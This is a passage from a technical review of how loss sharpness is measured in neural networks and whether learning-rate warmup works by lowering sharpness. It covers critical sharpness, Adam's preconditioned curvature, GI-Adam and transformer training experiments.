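Lee and Lee measured the time and memory needed to estimate sharpness on a network with only 777,000 parameters. Eight Lanczos steps took 110 milliseconds per training step, compared with 5 for the realized edge ζ, and needed two and a half times as much memory. ζ needs less of both because it is calculated from only the gradient, the update and the change in the loss. It is exact only for full batches, because the loss function changes from one mini-batch to the next.

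Kalra and colleagues describe further obstacles to measuring sharpness in language models. Training code relies on optimized attention routines such as FlashAttention, which typically don't implement second derivatives, so automatic differentiation cannot compute Hv. Iterative solvers can also need hundreds of these products and sometimes fail to converge. As a result, most sharpness studies used models with around 10 million parameters.

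### Reusing the last eigenvector

Ramasinghe and colleagues cut the number of products by starting power iteration from the previous training step's answer. This helps only if the sharpest direction turns slowly. They prove that the sine of the angle it turns in one step is at most

(M₃ / gap) · |Δθ|

Here M₃ limits how fast the Hessian can change, the gap is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, and |Δθ| is the length of the step. They then computed the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer at every training step. The sharpest direction usually turned by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), with a few larger jumps.

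If the starting vector is 0.1 radians from the top eigenvector and no eigenvalue is negative, the sharpness estimate from it is at most 1% too low, before any new multiplication.

For Adam, they apply the same procedure to RHR. Each iteration multiplies the vector by R, takes one Hessian-vector product, and multiplies by R again. The divisors change between training steps, so the previous eigenvector first needs converting to the new units. The method can skip this conversion because, with β₂ near 1, the divisors change slowly and the old direction remains useful.

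On the four-layer model, five iterations starting from the previous eigenvector gave accurate estimates. Starting from a random vector gave larger errors even after twenty or more iterations, partly because some random vectors were poor starting points. The researchers used the method to track transformers of up to 3 billion parameters during training.

The accuracy check covers only the small model, because nobody can compute the exact sharpness of the large ones. The bound is weakest when the parameters take long steps or the two largest eigenvalues are close, as they may be during an instability. Close eigenvalues do little harm, because mixing two directions with nearly equal curvature hardly changes the estimated sharpness. A sudden jump to a new sharpest direction is more serious, because five iterations may miss it.

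The method also needs code that can compute Hessian-vector products. Five products take about as much compute as ten backward passes, while an ordinary training step needs one. Measuring sharpness at every step on full batches would therefore take several times as much compute as the training itself.

### Searching with forward passes

Kalra and colleagues avoid second derivatives altogether. They take the update direction u that the optimizer has already computed and ask how far the parameters can move along it before the loss ends up higher than it started. The smallest learning rate that raises the loss is the critical learning rate η_c, and the critical sharpness is

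λ_c = 2/η_c

Finding η_c takes two searches. The first search doubles a guess until the loss at the new position exceeds the current loss, or halves it if the initial guess is already too large. This leaves η_c between two values, one twice the other. The second search repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains η_c, until the two ends differ by less than one part in 16. Each test takes one forward pass and no gradient computation.

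Here is the search in the valley with curvatures 20 and 1, starting from (1, 1), where the loss is 10.5, with a first guess of 0.03:

| Learning rate tested | Loss after the step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.1 | lower, so double |
| 0.06 | 0.8 | lower, so double |
| 0.12 | 20.0 | higher, so η_c is between 0.06 and 0.12 |
| 0.09 | 6.8 | between 0.09 and 0.12 |
| 0.105 | 12.5 | between 0.09 and 0.105 |
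| 0.0975 | 9.4 | between 0.0975 and 0.105 |
| 0.10125 | 10.9 | between 0.0975 and 0.10125, so stop |

The midpoint of the last bracket is 0.0994, which gives a critical sharpness of 20.1, compared with the exact value of 19.95. This search took seven forward passes because the first guess was poor. In training, each search starts from the previous answer, and Kalra and colleagues find that five or six passes are usually enough.

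Their method also works on models trained by others. To measure the released OLMo 2 checkpoints, which come without Adam's running means, they fed each model 100 batches to rebuild the means, then averaged the critical learning rate over the next 100. The parameters stayed fixed during both steps.

### What critical sharpness leaves out

The quadratic approximation gives a formula for the same idea. Directional sharpness is

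λ_dir = uᵀHu / (uᵀg)

On a quadratic loss it equals the critical sharpness. For gradient descent, where u = g, it is the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the gradient's squared component along its eigenvector. It therefore never exceeds the sharpness, and it equals the sharpness only when the gradient points entirely along the sharpest direction.

The gap can be wide. Three points in the same valley, all with a sharpness of 20, have very different directional sharpness:

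| Point | Gradient | Directional sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (20, 1) | 19.95 |
| (0.05, 1) | (1, 1) | 10.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

For Adam without momentum, directional sharpness is the same kind of average over the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian. With momentum, it can exceed the largest eigenvalue because the update also depends on old gradients. The update can also point slightly uphill, in which case any small step raises the loss and no critical learning rate exists.

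Kalra and colleagues compared the measures on a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. With full batches, the sharpness rose steadily from early in training. Directional and critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the threshold of 2/η, presumably once the gradient turned towards the sharpest direction. With smaller batches, all three rose gradually. After reaching the threshold, the sharpness oscillated above it, while the other two measures stayed closer to it.

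They also cite an earlier study in which the critical learning rate reached 40/λ, twenty times the classical limit, when sharpness fell a lot during training. A low critical sharpness at one moment therefore shows only that the next step is safe. It doesn't prove that the loss is flat there or that training will be stable over many steps.

In a 100-million-parameter transformer, critical sharpness rose and fell with preconditioned sharpness but stayed lower. That supports using critical sharpness to track trends in models where other measures take too much compute. Its absolute value is harder to interpret, and a trend can also reflect a change in the update's direction.

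| Measure | What it measures | Stability limit | When it disagrees with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian sharpness | Curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction | 2/η for plain gradient descent | It can keep rising under Adam while preconditioned sharpness stays level, and it settles below 2/η with small batches. |
| Preconditioned sharpness | Curvature in the sharpest direction after Adam's rescaling | 38/η for Adam at β₁ = 0.9 | It changes when gradients grow or shrink, even if the Hessian does not. |
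| Directional sharpness | Curvature along the next update, from the quadratic approximation | 2/η for the next step | It is far below the sharpness when the update avoids the sharpest direction, and it differs from critical sharpness when the loss along the step is not quadratic. |
| Critical sharpness | How far the parameters can move along the next update before the loss rises | 2/η for the next step | It matches the sharpness only if the loss is nearly quadratic and the update lies along the sharpest direction, and it can miss an instability that takes many steps to grow. |

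## The argument that warmup works by lowering sharpness

Gilmer and colleagues derive the benefit of warmup from how training responds to a learning rate that is too high. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. If the sharpness is far above the stability threshold 2/η, training fails.
2. If the sharpness is slightly above 2/η, training is unstable for a while, but the instability moves the parameters to a flatter region, where training continues.
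3. Early in training, the sharpness is far above 2/η for the peak learning rate.
4. A run that starts at the peak rate therefore fails. A run that raises the rate gradually is only ever slightly above its current threshold, so the sharpness comes down in stages until the full rate is safe.

The earlier catapult example, the loss ½(uv − 1)², illustrates all four steps. The run at η = 0.2 moved from a curvature of about 16, where the highest stable rate is about 0.125, to one of about 2.3, where it is about 0.86. From the same starting point, a run at η = 0.5, four times the initial limit, diverges, with the loss going from 0.02 to 44 in two steps and to about 9,200 in three. A run that spends its first ten steps at 0.2 and then switches to 0.5 therefore trains smoothly.

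This would not work on a quadratic loss, where the curvature is the same everywhere and raising the learning rate slowly past 2/λ only postpones divergence. Warmup can help by lowering sharpness only if flatter regions exist and mild instability moves the parameters into them.

### Rates far above the threshold

Gilmer and colleagues tested the argument on a WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 by mini-batch gradient descent with momentum. They removed batch normalization, which normally makes this network easy to train. With a learning rate of 0.1 from the first step, the run diverged within 3 steps. With a linear warmup to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the sharpness fell gradually and training succeeded. They then raised the initial sharpness by multiplying all the initial weights by 1.5. This version diverged at rates above 0.01 without warmup, but it too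 trained successfully with warmup.

The pattern also held for other image networks and for transformers trained with momentum. Successful runs had sharpness at or below 2/η in the middle of training, and in diverging runs sharpness rose above 2/η shortly before they diverged. Some runs that started above 2/η recovered, but recovery was less likely the further above it they started.

High sharpness at the start of training also limits the benefit of large batches. Practitioners usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, because a less noisy gradient justifies a longer step. Gilmer and colleagues trained WideResNets with batches of 16 to 4,096 images and counted the steps to 85% validation accuracy. With batch normalization, the best learning rate and the speed-up both grew almost in proportion to the batch size. In the network with enlarged weights, the best rate stayed at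 about 0.003 for every batch size and was almost always the highest that did not diverge, so larger batches barely reduced the number of steps.

However, the sharpness at initialization doesn't reliably predict which runs will fail. Several of the models diverged although they started below 2/η. One was a WideResNet initialized with MetaInit, a procedure that adjusts the initial weights to make the loss less curved around them. Its sharpness rose past 2/η in the first steps, and the run diverged around step 90. This is consistent with the idea that crossing the threshold causes the failure, but the argument has to be based on the sharpness over the first hundred steps or so, not just at step 0.

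Other networks do not diverge even far above the limit. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with squared error and mini-batches of 512 images. They used constant learning rates, expressed as multiples of 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at initialization, and examined the first ten steps.

| Event | 5 layers, 512 channels | 10 layers, 128 channels |
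|---|---|---|
| The loss first rises above its starting value | 2.8/λ₀ | 36.8/λ₀ |
| The sharpness first rises above its starting value | 5.7/λ₀ | 39.4/λ₀ |
| Highest rate without divergence | 17.1/λ₀ | 48.5/λ₀ |

The shallow, wide network behaved roughly as the catapult theory of Lewkowycz and colleagues predicts. In the deep, narrow network, the sharpness dropped steeply in the first few steps, so the loss never exceeded its starting value, even at learning rates up to eighteen times the quadratic limit of 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial sharpness. On a quadratic loss, a first step at 36/λ₀ can lower the loss only if the average curvature along the step is below λ₀/18. The first step must therefore either have almost no component along the sharpest direction or reach a point where the quadratic approximation no longer holds.

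Learning rates as high as 40/λ₀ probably don't carry over to language models, which use cross-entropy. Kalra and Barkeshli found that training with cross-entropy was noisier. The training loss first spiked at a learning rate of about 4/λ₀ or somewhat higher, and narrower networks diverged at lower multiples of 1/λ₀ than wider ones did.

The highest usable learning rate is some constant divided by the sharpness, and the constant ranges from 4 in the solvable model to nearly 50 in the deep convolutional network, so "far above the threshold" has no fixed meaning. In their 2024 paper on warmup, Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that warmup may raise this constant as well as lower the sharpness. They do not test this, so part of warmup's benefit could come from a change that doesn't show up in the sharpness at a single point.

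### Rates slightly above the threshold

Evidence that a mild instability lowers the sharpness comes from the warmup period. Gilmer and colleagues found that the sharpness stayed close to the threshold 2/η for much of the warmup, falling as the threshold fell. When they changed the length of the warmup, the sharpness fell at a different speed. If the network alone had set the pace, the sharpness would not have followed the schedule. They conclude that the rising learning rate "pushes" the parameters towards flatter regions.

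In these experiments, 2/η is only a rough estimate of the stability threshold, because momentum changes the threshold and small batches lower it. In the WideResNet without batch normalization, the sharpness settled well below 2/η with batches of 32 images and approached it with batches of 2,048. The threshold also changes during the first steps, because the running sum of gradients starts at zero. The first step has the same threshold as plain gradient descent, and the momentum threshold applies only after the sum has built up.

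A sudden jump in the learning rate can cause a catapult, but a gradual rise makes it much easier to cause one safely. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (2023) describes a test on a linear diagonal network, a linear model whose coefficients are products of trainable weights. The learning rate was held at 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 steps, until the loss was near zero, and then raised to 0.0023 in one step. This caused a catapult, but the second rate had to be tuned carefully to avoid divergence. With linear warmup, it was enough to stop raising the rate as soon as the sharpness crossed the threshold. Warmup therefore reaches a rate high enough to cause an instability but low enough to avoid divergence, which would otherwise take trial and error to find.

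If warmup works by lowering the sharpness, then other ways of lowering it early should work as well. Gilmer and colleagues compared warmup with three initialization methods designed for networks without normalization: MetaInit, Fixup and GradInit. These are the test accuracies:

| Network without normalization | Dataset | With 1,000 steps of warmup | With a special initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
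| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 97.1% (MetaInit) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% (Fixup), 76.0% (MetaInit), 76.2% (GradInit) |

The initialization results come from the original papers on each method, so small differences between the columns mean little. The ResNet-50 run also used gradient clipping, which reduces the step in steep regions too, by shortening any gradient longer than a set limit. In the first version of the paper, Gilmer and colleagues credited the result to warmup alone. In the version published in 2022, they write that "warmup and/or gradient clipping alone" can match the initialization methods.

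Special initializations start a run in a flat region but don't keep it there. When GradInit was used on a DenseNet, an image network with many connections between layers, the sharpness started far below 2/η. It rose within a few steps and from then on was nearly identical to that of a run with ordinary initialization. Any advantage from GradInit therefore had to come from preventing divergence in the first steps.

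Warmup also has limits that the argument does not explain. A DenseNet variant started out sharper with batch normalization than without it. As the argument implies, the network with batch normalization diverged at lower learning rates, but with warmup it trained at rates above 0.1. The network without batch normalization diverged at those rates with or without warmup. In a six-layer translation transformer without layer normalization, the first gradient had a length of about 10²⁰, and warmup could not start training until the team shrank the initial weights to a quarter of their size.

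### Networks that need no warmup

The step most open to doubt is the claim that early sharpness is too high for the peak learning rate. Two of the most popular networks that Gilmer and colleagues tested, the standard ResNet-50 and the WideResNet with batch normalization, had low sharpness throughout training, and neither benefited from warmup at the rates the team tried. The standard ResNet-50 trained at learning rates as high as 10 from the first step, whereas a version with the normalization and ReLU layers placed differently in each block had higher initial sharpness and diverged above 0.5.

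These cases fit the curvature account, which predicts that a slow start won't help a network that starts flat. But they also mean that the account doesn't justify warmup in general. Whether it applies has to be checked for each combination of network, initialization and optimizer. Language models are not a simple case either, since Zhou and colleagues found that their sharpness is very low at initialization, jumps after the first update and only then falls.

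### When sharpness rises or falls by itself

During warmup, the rising learning rate lowers the threshold, while ordinary descent changes the sharpness, as it does even at a constant learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli separate these two effects with the self-stabilization model, in which each step changes the sharpness by η(α − βx²). The term α is the drift from ordinary descent, and βx² is the reduction from bouncing. Damian and colleagues had assumed a constant learning rate and a positive α, meaning that the sharpness naturally rises. Kalra and Barkeshli let the learning rate increase and allow α to be negative.

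They produced both cases with the same network of four 512-unit layers, changing only the scaling of the layers and the peak learning rate. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent with squared error on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The standard scaling gives the untrained network large outputs, while the other scaling, the maximal update parameterization, makes them small.

| Scaling | Initial sharpness | Peak rate | Threshold at the peak rate | Natural drift of the sharpness |
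|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal update | 0.05 | 20 | 0.1 | rises |
| Standard | 50 | 0.64 | 3.1 | falls |

With the maximal update scaling, the sharpness rises while the threshold 2/η falls, which Kalra and Barkeshli liken to a "head-on collision". Once they meet, each instability lowers the sharpness and natural sharpening raises it again. This cycle repeats until the end of warmup and keeps the sharpness near 2/η. A longer warmup gives the sharpness more time to rise, so the first instability comes at a lower learning rate. It is also milder, because the threshold is falling more slowly.

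Warmup is unnecessary here, as it was for the VGG network described earlier, because the threshold at the peak learning rate is twice the initial sharpness.

With the standard scaling, both the sharpness and the threshold fall, and an instability, called a "rear-end collision", occurs only if the threshold falls faster. A 64-step warmup to 0.64 raises the learning rate by 0.01 per step, so it reaches 0.04, the stability limit for a sharpness of 50, at step 4. The run became unstable within ten steps. A 1,024-step warmup doesn't reach 0.04 until step 64, and by then the sharpness has already fallen. The catapults come later and are smaller, and in some runs a long enough warmup can avoid them.

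The catapults are also further apart than in the first case. Each one leaves the sharpness well below the threshold, and the sharpness does not rise naturally afterward, so the learning rate has to increase a good deal before the next instability. Eventually the run may reach a region so flat that the sharpness starts to rise naturally, and the cycle of repeated catapults begins.

When the sharpness would otherwise rise, the increasing learning rate during warmup forces it down, but when the sharpness falls on its own, warmup may not affect it and may only keep the steps small until it has fallen. This second mechanism agrees with the textbook advice to fit the step size to the curvature, even though the schedule is usually set in advance.

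In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) use a two-layer linear network trained on one example to explain why the sharpness falls on its own early in training and rises later. They trace both changes to the initialization and scaling of the weights. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) obtain a more precise result for a nearly identical model. If its two weights start small and equal, the sharpness falls until their product reaches half the target, then rises. This matches the two-weight example used earlier to explain progressive sharpening.

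Alimisis and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They assume that the curvature is at most a straight-line function of how far the loss is above its minimum L*:

sharpness ≤ H₀ + H₁(L − L*)

The constants H₀ and H₁ depend on the network and the data. Suppose H₀ = 1 and H₁ = 4. When the loss is 10 above its minimum, the bound on the sharpness is 41, which guarantees stability only for learning rates below about 0.05. When the loss is 1 above its minimum, the bound is 5 and the limit on the learning rate is 0.4. When it is 0.25 above, the limit is 1. A schedule that follows the limit starts low and rises as the loss falls, which is a form of warmup.

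They prove that, on losses that satisfy the condition, gradient descent converges faster with such a schedule than with a fixed rate. They also show that several simple networks satisfy the condition if their weights are restricted. An older condition ties the curvature to the length of the gradient instead. Because the gradient often grows during the first steps, that condition would imply that the learning rate should fall then.

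In experiments on language and vision models, a one-parameter schedule derived from the new condition matched a tuned linear warmup and did better than no warmup. This is good evidence that warmup can help even when there is no instability. But the bound is only an upper limit and is of little use once progressive sharpening begins, because the sharpness then rises while the loss keeps falling.

### Peak rate and warmup length

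Most comparisons of runs with and without warmup also change the peak learning rate, because warmup makes higher peak rates usable. Kalra and Barkeshli varied warmup length and peak rate separately. They trained a WideResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps by mini-batch gradient descent, using many combinations of the two. The peak rates started at 1/λ₀ and doubled from one setting to the next until training diverged. They plotted the best test accuracy of each combination as a heatmap, leaving the cells of diverging runs blank.

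Longer warmups moved the boundary of the blank region to higher peak rates. Away from that boundary, accuracy depended mainly on the peak rate and hardly at all on warmup length. With the standard scaling and squared error, no constant-rate run reached the best accuracy, because the best peak rates were usable only after a warmup. With the maximal update scaling, constant-rate runs did reach the best accuracy, and warmup only widened the range of peak rates that gave it. The wider range still makes the peak rate easier to choose.

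Warmup made less difference with cross-entropy than with squared error. It helped more with momentum, because momentum lowered the highest peak learning rate that worked without warmup. The general pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two harder image datasets. Each heatmap took about 100 GPU hours. The team did not repeat the runs to estimate random variation, but neighbouring cells gave similar results.

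The heatmaps are strong evidence against the idea that starting at a low learning rate in itself makes a better model. They are weaker evidence about sharpness, because accuracy and divergence don't identify the mechanism, and anything else that ruins early training at high learning rates would produce a similar boundary.

Kalra and Barkeshli also tested the mechanism more directly by starting warmup at the critical learning rate η_c instead of at zero. If warmup works by bringing the learning rate up to the point of instability, the steps spent below that point are mostly wasted. They found η_c at initialization using a line search with forward passes. With the same increase per step, starting at η_c shortens warmup by a fraction η_c/η_peak. For example, a 1,000-step warmup to four times the critical rate becomes 250 steps shorter. On CIFAR-10, with Adam and a 4,096-step warmup, accuracy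 was 94.61% with the higher starting rate and 94.62% when starting at zero.

Kalra and Barkeshli extended the idea to a schedule that consists only of catapults. It raises the learning rate just past the critical value, waits until the loss has spiked and fallen below its earlier value, then measures the critical rate again and repeats until it reaches the target. On a fully connected network, this schedule reached high rates without a preset warmup length. It still needs a setting for the size of each spike, and they present the results as preliminary.

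### Why Adam starts at a high preconditioned sharpness

In the same type of fully connected network trained with full-batch Adam, the preconditioned sharpness began at about 10⁵ with the maximal update scaling and 10⁶ with the standard scaling. The ordinary sharpness was far below its threshold with both scalings, and the loss spiked when the preconditioned sharpness crossed its threshold.

Adam's preconditioned sharpness is high at the start of training because its first divisors are roughly the sizes of the first gradients, and some of those gradients are almost zero by chance. For a parameter with a curvature of 0.01 and a first gradient of 10⁻⁶, the divisor is about 10⁻⁷, including the factor of 1 − β₁ = 0.1 that Kalra and Barkeshli use. The preconditioned curvature is then 0.01/10⁻⁷ = 10⁵. One such parameter is enough to make the preconditioned sharpness at least that large, because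 the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as every entry on its diagonal.

These values are far too high for ordinary learning rates. Under the usual threshold of 38/η, a preconditioned sharpness of 10⁶ allows a rate of at most 3.8·10⁻⁵, while the peak rate in that experiment was 10⁻³.

The preconditioned sharpness drops quickly once training begins, even if the Hessian doesn't change. If the parameter's second gradient is 10⁻³, the square root of the corrected running mean, √v̂, rises to about 7·10⁻⁴, 700 times its first value, and the preconditioned curvature falls by the same factor. Adam thus produces an extreme form of the natural fall in sharpness, even in networks that start in a flat region. Warmup keeps the learning rate low for the first steps, which gives the divisors time to grow.

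Taking full-sized steps too early can do lasting damage under Adam, because a catapult produces very large gradients for a few steps and Adam's divisors shrink back slowly afterwards. For example, if β₂ = 0.999 and the first ten gradients of a run are 100 times their usual size, but all later ones are normal, Adam's steps are just over an eighth of their normal size at step 1,000 and half their normal size at step 3,500.

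This may explain a difference between the heatmaps. With plain mini-batch gradient descent, the best peak learning rates were close to the boundary where training diverged, but with Adam, performance declined well before the boundary. Staying further from the boundary is therefore better with Adam, and a longer warmup helps more.

Runs past Adam's boundary also failed differently, in that the loss stayed finite but stopped improving. In a WideResNet without warmup, this failure first appeared at a peak learning rate of about 0.02, and the loss did not diverge even at rates near 150. In the failed networks, Kalra and Barkeshli often found layers or blocks that output only zeros, which left almost no gradient to train the rest. They do not know why this happens.

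### Starting Adam from the first gradient

If the first divisors are too small, a direct remedy is to make them larger. Kalra and Barkeshli propose GI-Adam (gradient-initialized Adam), which changes Adam only by starting v, the running mean of squared gradients, at the square of the first gradient, g₀², instead of at zero.

This turns out to be a warmup in disguise. Suppose that a parameter's squared gradient averages σ² during early training. After t steps, the average value of v is

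β₂ᵗv₀ + (1 − β₂ᵗ)σ²

where v₀ is the starting value. Under Adam v₀ is zero, hence the usual correction, which divides v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Under GI-Adam v₀ already averages σ², so v is right without any correction. GI-Adam makes the correction anyway. The result is a v̂ that is too large by 1/(1 − β₂ᵗ), and since Adam divides the step by the square root of v̂, the effective learning rate is

η_t = η · √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

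For β₂ = 0.999 the factor rises as follows:

| Step | GI-Adam's factor √(1 − β₂ᵗ) | Linear warmup over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1 |

The rate rises faster than in a linear warmup at first and more slowly later, passing 95% of its full value at about step 2,300. The factor depends only on β₂, so nobody has to choose a warmup length.

By this formula, the initial preconditioned sharpness should fall by a factor of about 32. In the fully connected networks it fell somewhat more, from about 10⁵ to 2,000 with one scaling and from 10⁶ to 10⁴ with the other. Both new values are below the threshold for the peak rates in those experiments, and the early loss spike in the standard network disappeared. GI-Adam also trained image networks and small transformers at higher peak rates than Adam could.

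On CIFAR-10, the team compared it with Adam and with RAdam, a variant of Adam whose designers attribute the need for warmup to unreliable early gradient statistics. These are the average test accuracies of a WideResNet over five initializations:

| Warmup | Adam | RAdam | GI-Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.15% | 94.42% | 94.61% |
| 4,096 steps | 94.62% | 94.65% | 94.65% |

With a long warmup, the three optimizers differ by no more than the variation between runs, which is up to 0.25 points. Without warmup, GI-Adam matches Adam with 4,096 steps of warmup. The difference is about half a point, and all the models in the study are small.

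To test whether the information in the first gradient matters, Kalra and Barkeshli started v from random values with the same overall size as the gradients, instead of from g₀². This also improved on Adam. Since random numbers hold no information about any particular parameter, the benefit must come mostly from the size of the starting values. That counts against the idea that warmup helps by giving Adam time to collect accurate statistics. So does the high initial preconditioned sharpness in full-batch runs, where the gradients contain no sampling noise.

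The control provides less evidence about curvature. Both the random start and GI-Adam shorten Adam's first steps, so they would help regardless of why long first steps are harmful. The results show that the size of the early steps matters, but not that sharpness makes long steps harmful.

### Whether the schedule produces the low sharpness

The sharpness also follows the learning rate without warmup, as in the runs where the rate was cut. Any run that doesn't diverge at a high rate ends up with low sharpness, however it reached that rate, so some of the fall during warmup would happen even if it didn't contribute to the benefit. Kalra and colleagues saw the sharpness follow a whole schedule in a transformer trained with AdamW. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed.

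A plot of falling sharpness during warmup is weak evidence that warmup works by lowering sharpness. Even if runs without warmup failed for a reason unrelated to curvature, sharpness would still fall in the runs with warmup because their learning rate was rising, and the plot would look the same.

Better evidence comes from changing the starting sharpness while keeping the schedule the same. In the WideResNet, multiplying the initial weights by 1.5 lowered the highest usable learning rate without warmup from about 0.1 to about 0.01, and MetaInit made 0.1 usable without warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli removed the last normalization layer from a small transformer trained by plain mini-batch gradient descent. This made the initial sharpness a hundred times higher, and the network then needed warmup to perform well. All of these changes affected the need for warmup as the curvature account predicts.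 But rescaling weights and removing normalization also change the size of the gradients and of the network's outputs, so the experiments do not isolate sharpness as the cause.

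## What has been measured early in transformer training

The curvature explanation of warmup assumes that a transformer's loss is too sharp, early in training, for the peak learning rate. This could happen in three ways. The sharpness could be high at the random starting weights. It could start low and jump during the first few updates. Or the preconditioned sharpness could be high when Adam starts, because its divisors are still small, even if the ordinary sharpness is low.

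Better initial weights would help a network that starts sharp, but might do little for one that becomes sharp because of its first updates. If the cause is small divisors in Adam's update, changing Adam's starting state could fix the problem without changing the initial weights.

### At the starting weights

A standard transformer begins training in a flat region of the loss. Kalra and Barkeshli trained small GPT-2-style models, with four layers and 128 numbers in each token's vector, to predict the next token in Wikipedia text. They class these models with networks that start in flat regions and move into sharper ones as they train, and they attribute the flat start to the normalization layers, which keep an untrained network's outputs small.

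Sharpness is low when the outputs are small because the predictions are then almost uniform. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this makes the softmax factor only about 1/50,000, and that factor multiplies the main part of the Hessian, which is built from the gradients of the outputs.

The flat start also affects the first step. In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, transformers trained by plain mini-batch gradient descent were the only networks that showed no catapult at the start. Without a catapult, the line search has no critical learning rate to find, so they suggest starting the warmup at roughly a tenth of the target rate instead.

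Zhou and colleagues also report, in a footnote, that the sharpness of much larger models is extremely low at initialization and rises steeply after the first update. Their abstract seems to contradict this by describing the sharpness as initially high, but their curves begin after that update.

Gilmer and colleagues trained six-layer language models on LM1B, a benchmark of about a billion words. Some of these models diverged even though their sharpness started below 2/η, both with layer normalization before each sub-layer and with normalization after it. High initial sharpness therefore can't be the general reason that transformers need warmup, though it may be the reason in networks without normalization, which can start out extremely sharp.

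### The first updates

The LM1B models diverged because their sharpness did not stay low. Gilmer and colleagues found that it rose rapidly in the first steps of the failing runs. They trained these models with Nesterov momentum at β = 0.9, which lowers the stability threshold from 2/η to about 1.36/η, so a model with an initial sharpness of 1.5/η is already unstable. This could explain some of the failures, but not the measured rise.

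Gilmer and colleagues also found that the LM1B transformers, unlike the other models they trained with momentum, did not sharpen progressively. They do not explain this exception. In the small transformer that Cohen and colleagues trained on full batches, sharpness rose to 2/η at every learning rate η. Noise from the mini-batches may have slowed the rise in the LM1B transformers or stopped it early, as theories of mini-batch training predict.

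Gilmer and colleagues' translation models failed with 0, 400 and 4,000 steps of warmup. The original transformer also warmed up for 4,000 steps, but it used Adam, while these runs probably used SGD with momentum. Gilmer and colleagues do not name the optimizer for these runs, but they compare the sharpness with 2/η and write elsewhere in the paper that the equivalent limit for Adam was unclear to them. If the runs did use SGD with momentum, they show that a 4,000-step warmup can be too short for a transformer trained with that optimizer at a high peak rate, and they are not evidence that warmup fails in ordinary transformer training.

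Zhou and colleagues give the clearest record of the first training steps under AdamW. They trained LLaMA 2-style models with 93 million and 170 million parameters on educational web text, in batches of about 7.8 million tokens, which keeps gradient noise low. They shortened the warmup to 16 steps and then held the learning rate at one of five peaks between 0.0005 and 0.008. In every setting the loss stalled around the end of the warmup, and higher peak learning rates produced higher spikes in the loss.

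In the runs with a peak learning rate of about 0.001, the estimated largest eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian fell steeply after the jump at the first update. The same fall appeared in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, in LLaMA-style models of 270 million and 530 million parameters, and with two other optimizers, Lion and Adam-mini. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount and keeps no running mean of squared gradients, so the fall is not specific to Adam.

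The softmax factor may be one reason for the jump. If a model has learned only how common each token is, and the two most common tokens make up 5% and 4% of the text, then the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is between 0.04 and 0.05, because it always lies between the two largest probabilities. That is at least 2,000 times its value under uniform predictions. The model can't learn every token's frequency in a single small update, but even partial progress would raise the factor a great deal. This explanation is a guess from the formula that nobody has tested in these runs, and it doesn't explain why the sharpness then falls.

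Zhou and colleagues conclude that a short warmup fails because the learning rate rises while the loss is still sharp. This is consistent with the timing of the loss spikes, which came early, when the measured sharpness was highest. They also varied the warmup from 32 to 1,024 steps at the highest peak learning rate and found that spikes were more likely with shorter warmups.

The link from sharpness to the spikes is weaker than the timing suggests, because the derived stability condition concerns the preconditioned Hessian, while the plotted eigenvalues belong to the ordinary one. Under AdamW, the eigenvalues of the two can change differently. For example, if the ordinary sharpness and the gradients both shrink tenfold, AdamW's divisors eventually shrink tenfold too, and the preconditioned sharpness returns to its original value.

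They also plotted the loss along a fixed random direction from successive checkpoints, and the curves grew wider as training went on. This is evidence that the loss flattened overall, but it is weak evidence about the sharpest direction, because the curvature along a random direction depends, on average, on the sum of all the eigenvalues. In a model with 170 million parameters, an eigenvalue of 1,000 would contribute less than 1% of that sum if the others averaged 0.001.

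The plateaus are ambiguous too. Zhou and colleagues explain them with a version of the descent lemma, in which the guaranteed decrease in loss at each step shrinks to zero as the learning rate approaches the stability limit. But the actual decrease can be much larger than this guaranteed minimum. A plateau is expected near the limit only if most of the update lies along the sharpest directions.

To test whether AdamW's startup caused the instability, the team repeated the short-warmup runs with Muon, an optimizer that makes the update of each weight matrix about equally strong in all directions. The spikes and plateaus remained, and they took this to rule out AdamW's startup as the cause. The result does show that the instability does not require small divisors. But Muon's steps, like Adam's, do not shrink when the gradients are small, so its first steps can also be too long for reasons unrelated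 to sharpness. The team reported only loss curves for Muon.

Another test used no warmup and a smaller batch of 0.49 million tokens. The spikes were larger and came almost at the start. Because both the warmup and the batch size changed, the test shows little more than that small batches don't make warmup unnecessary.

### Adam's first divisors

Kalra and Barkeshli measured preconditioned sharpness between 10⁵ and 10⁶ at the start of Adam training in fully connected networks. Their main account of the mechanism gives no corresponding figure for transformers. They do show that a longer warmup let small transformers train at higher peak learning rates under Adam, although the same kind of model starts flat and has no initial catapult under plain mini-batch gradient descent. This is what one would expect if Adam's divisors were the problem, but the evidence is a map of final losses, which doesn't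 measure curvature.

Gilmer and colleagues measured curvature under Adam in a small test described in an appendix. They trained three transformers, each with a different warmup length, and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian. The limit of 2/η did not match the data, so they fitted a limit of 40/η by eye. Training became unstable exactly when the eigenvalue crossed that limit.

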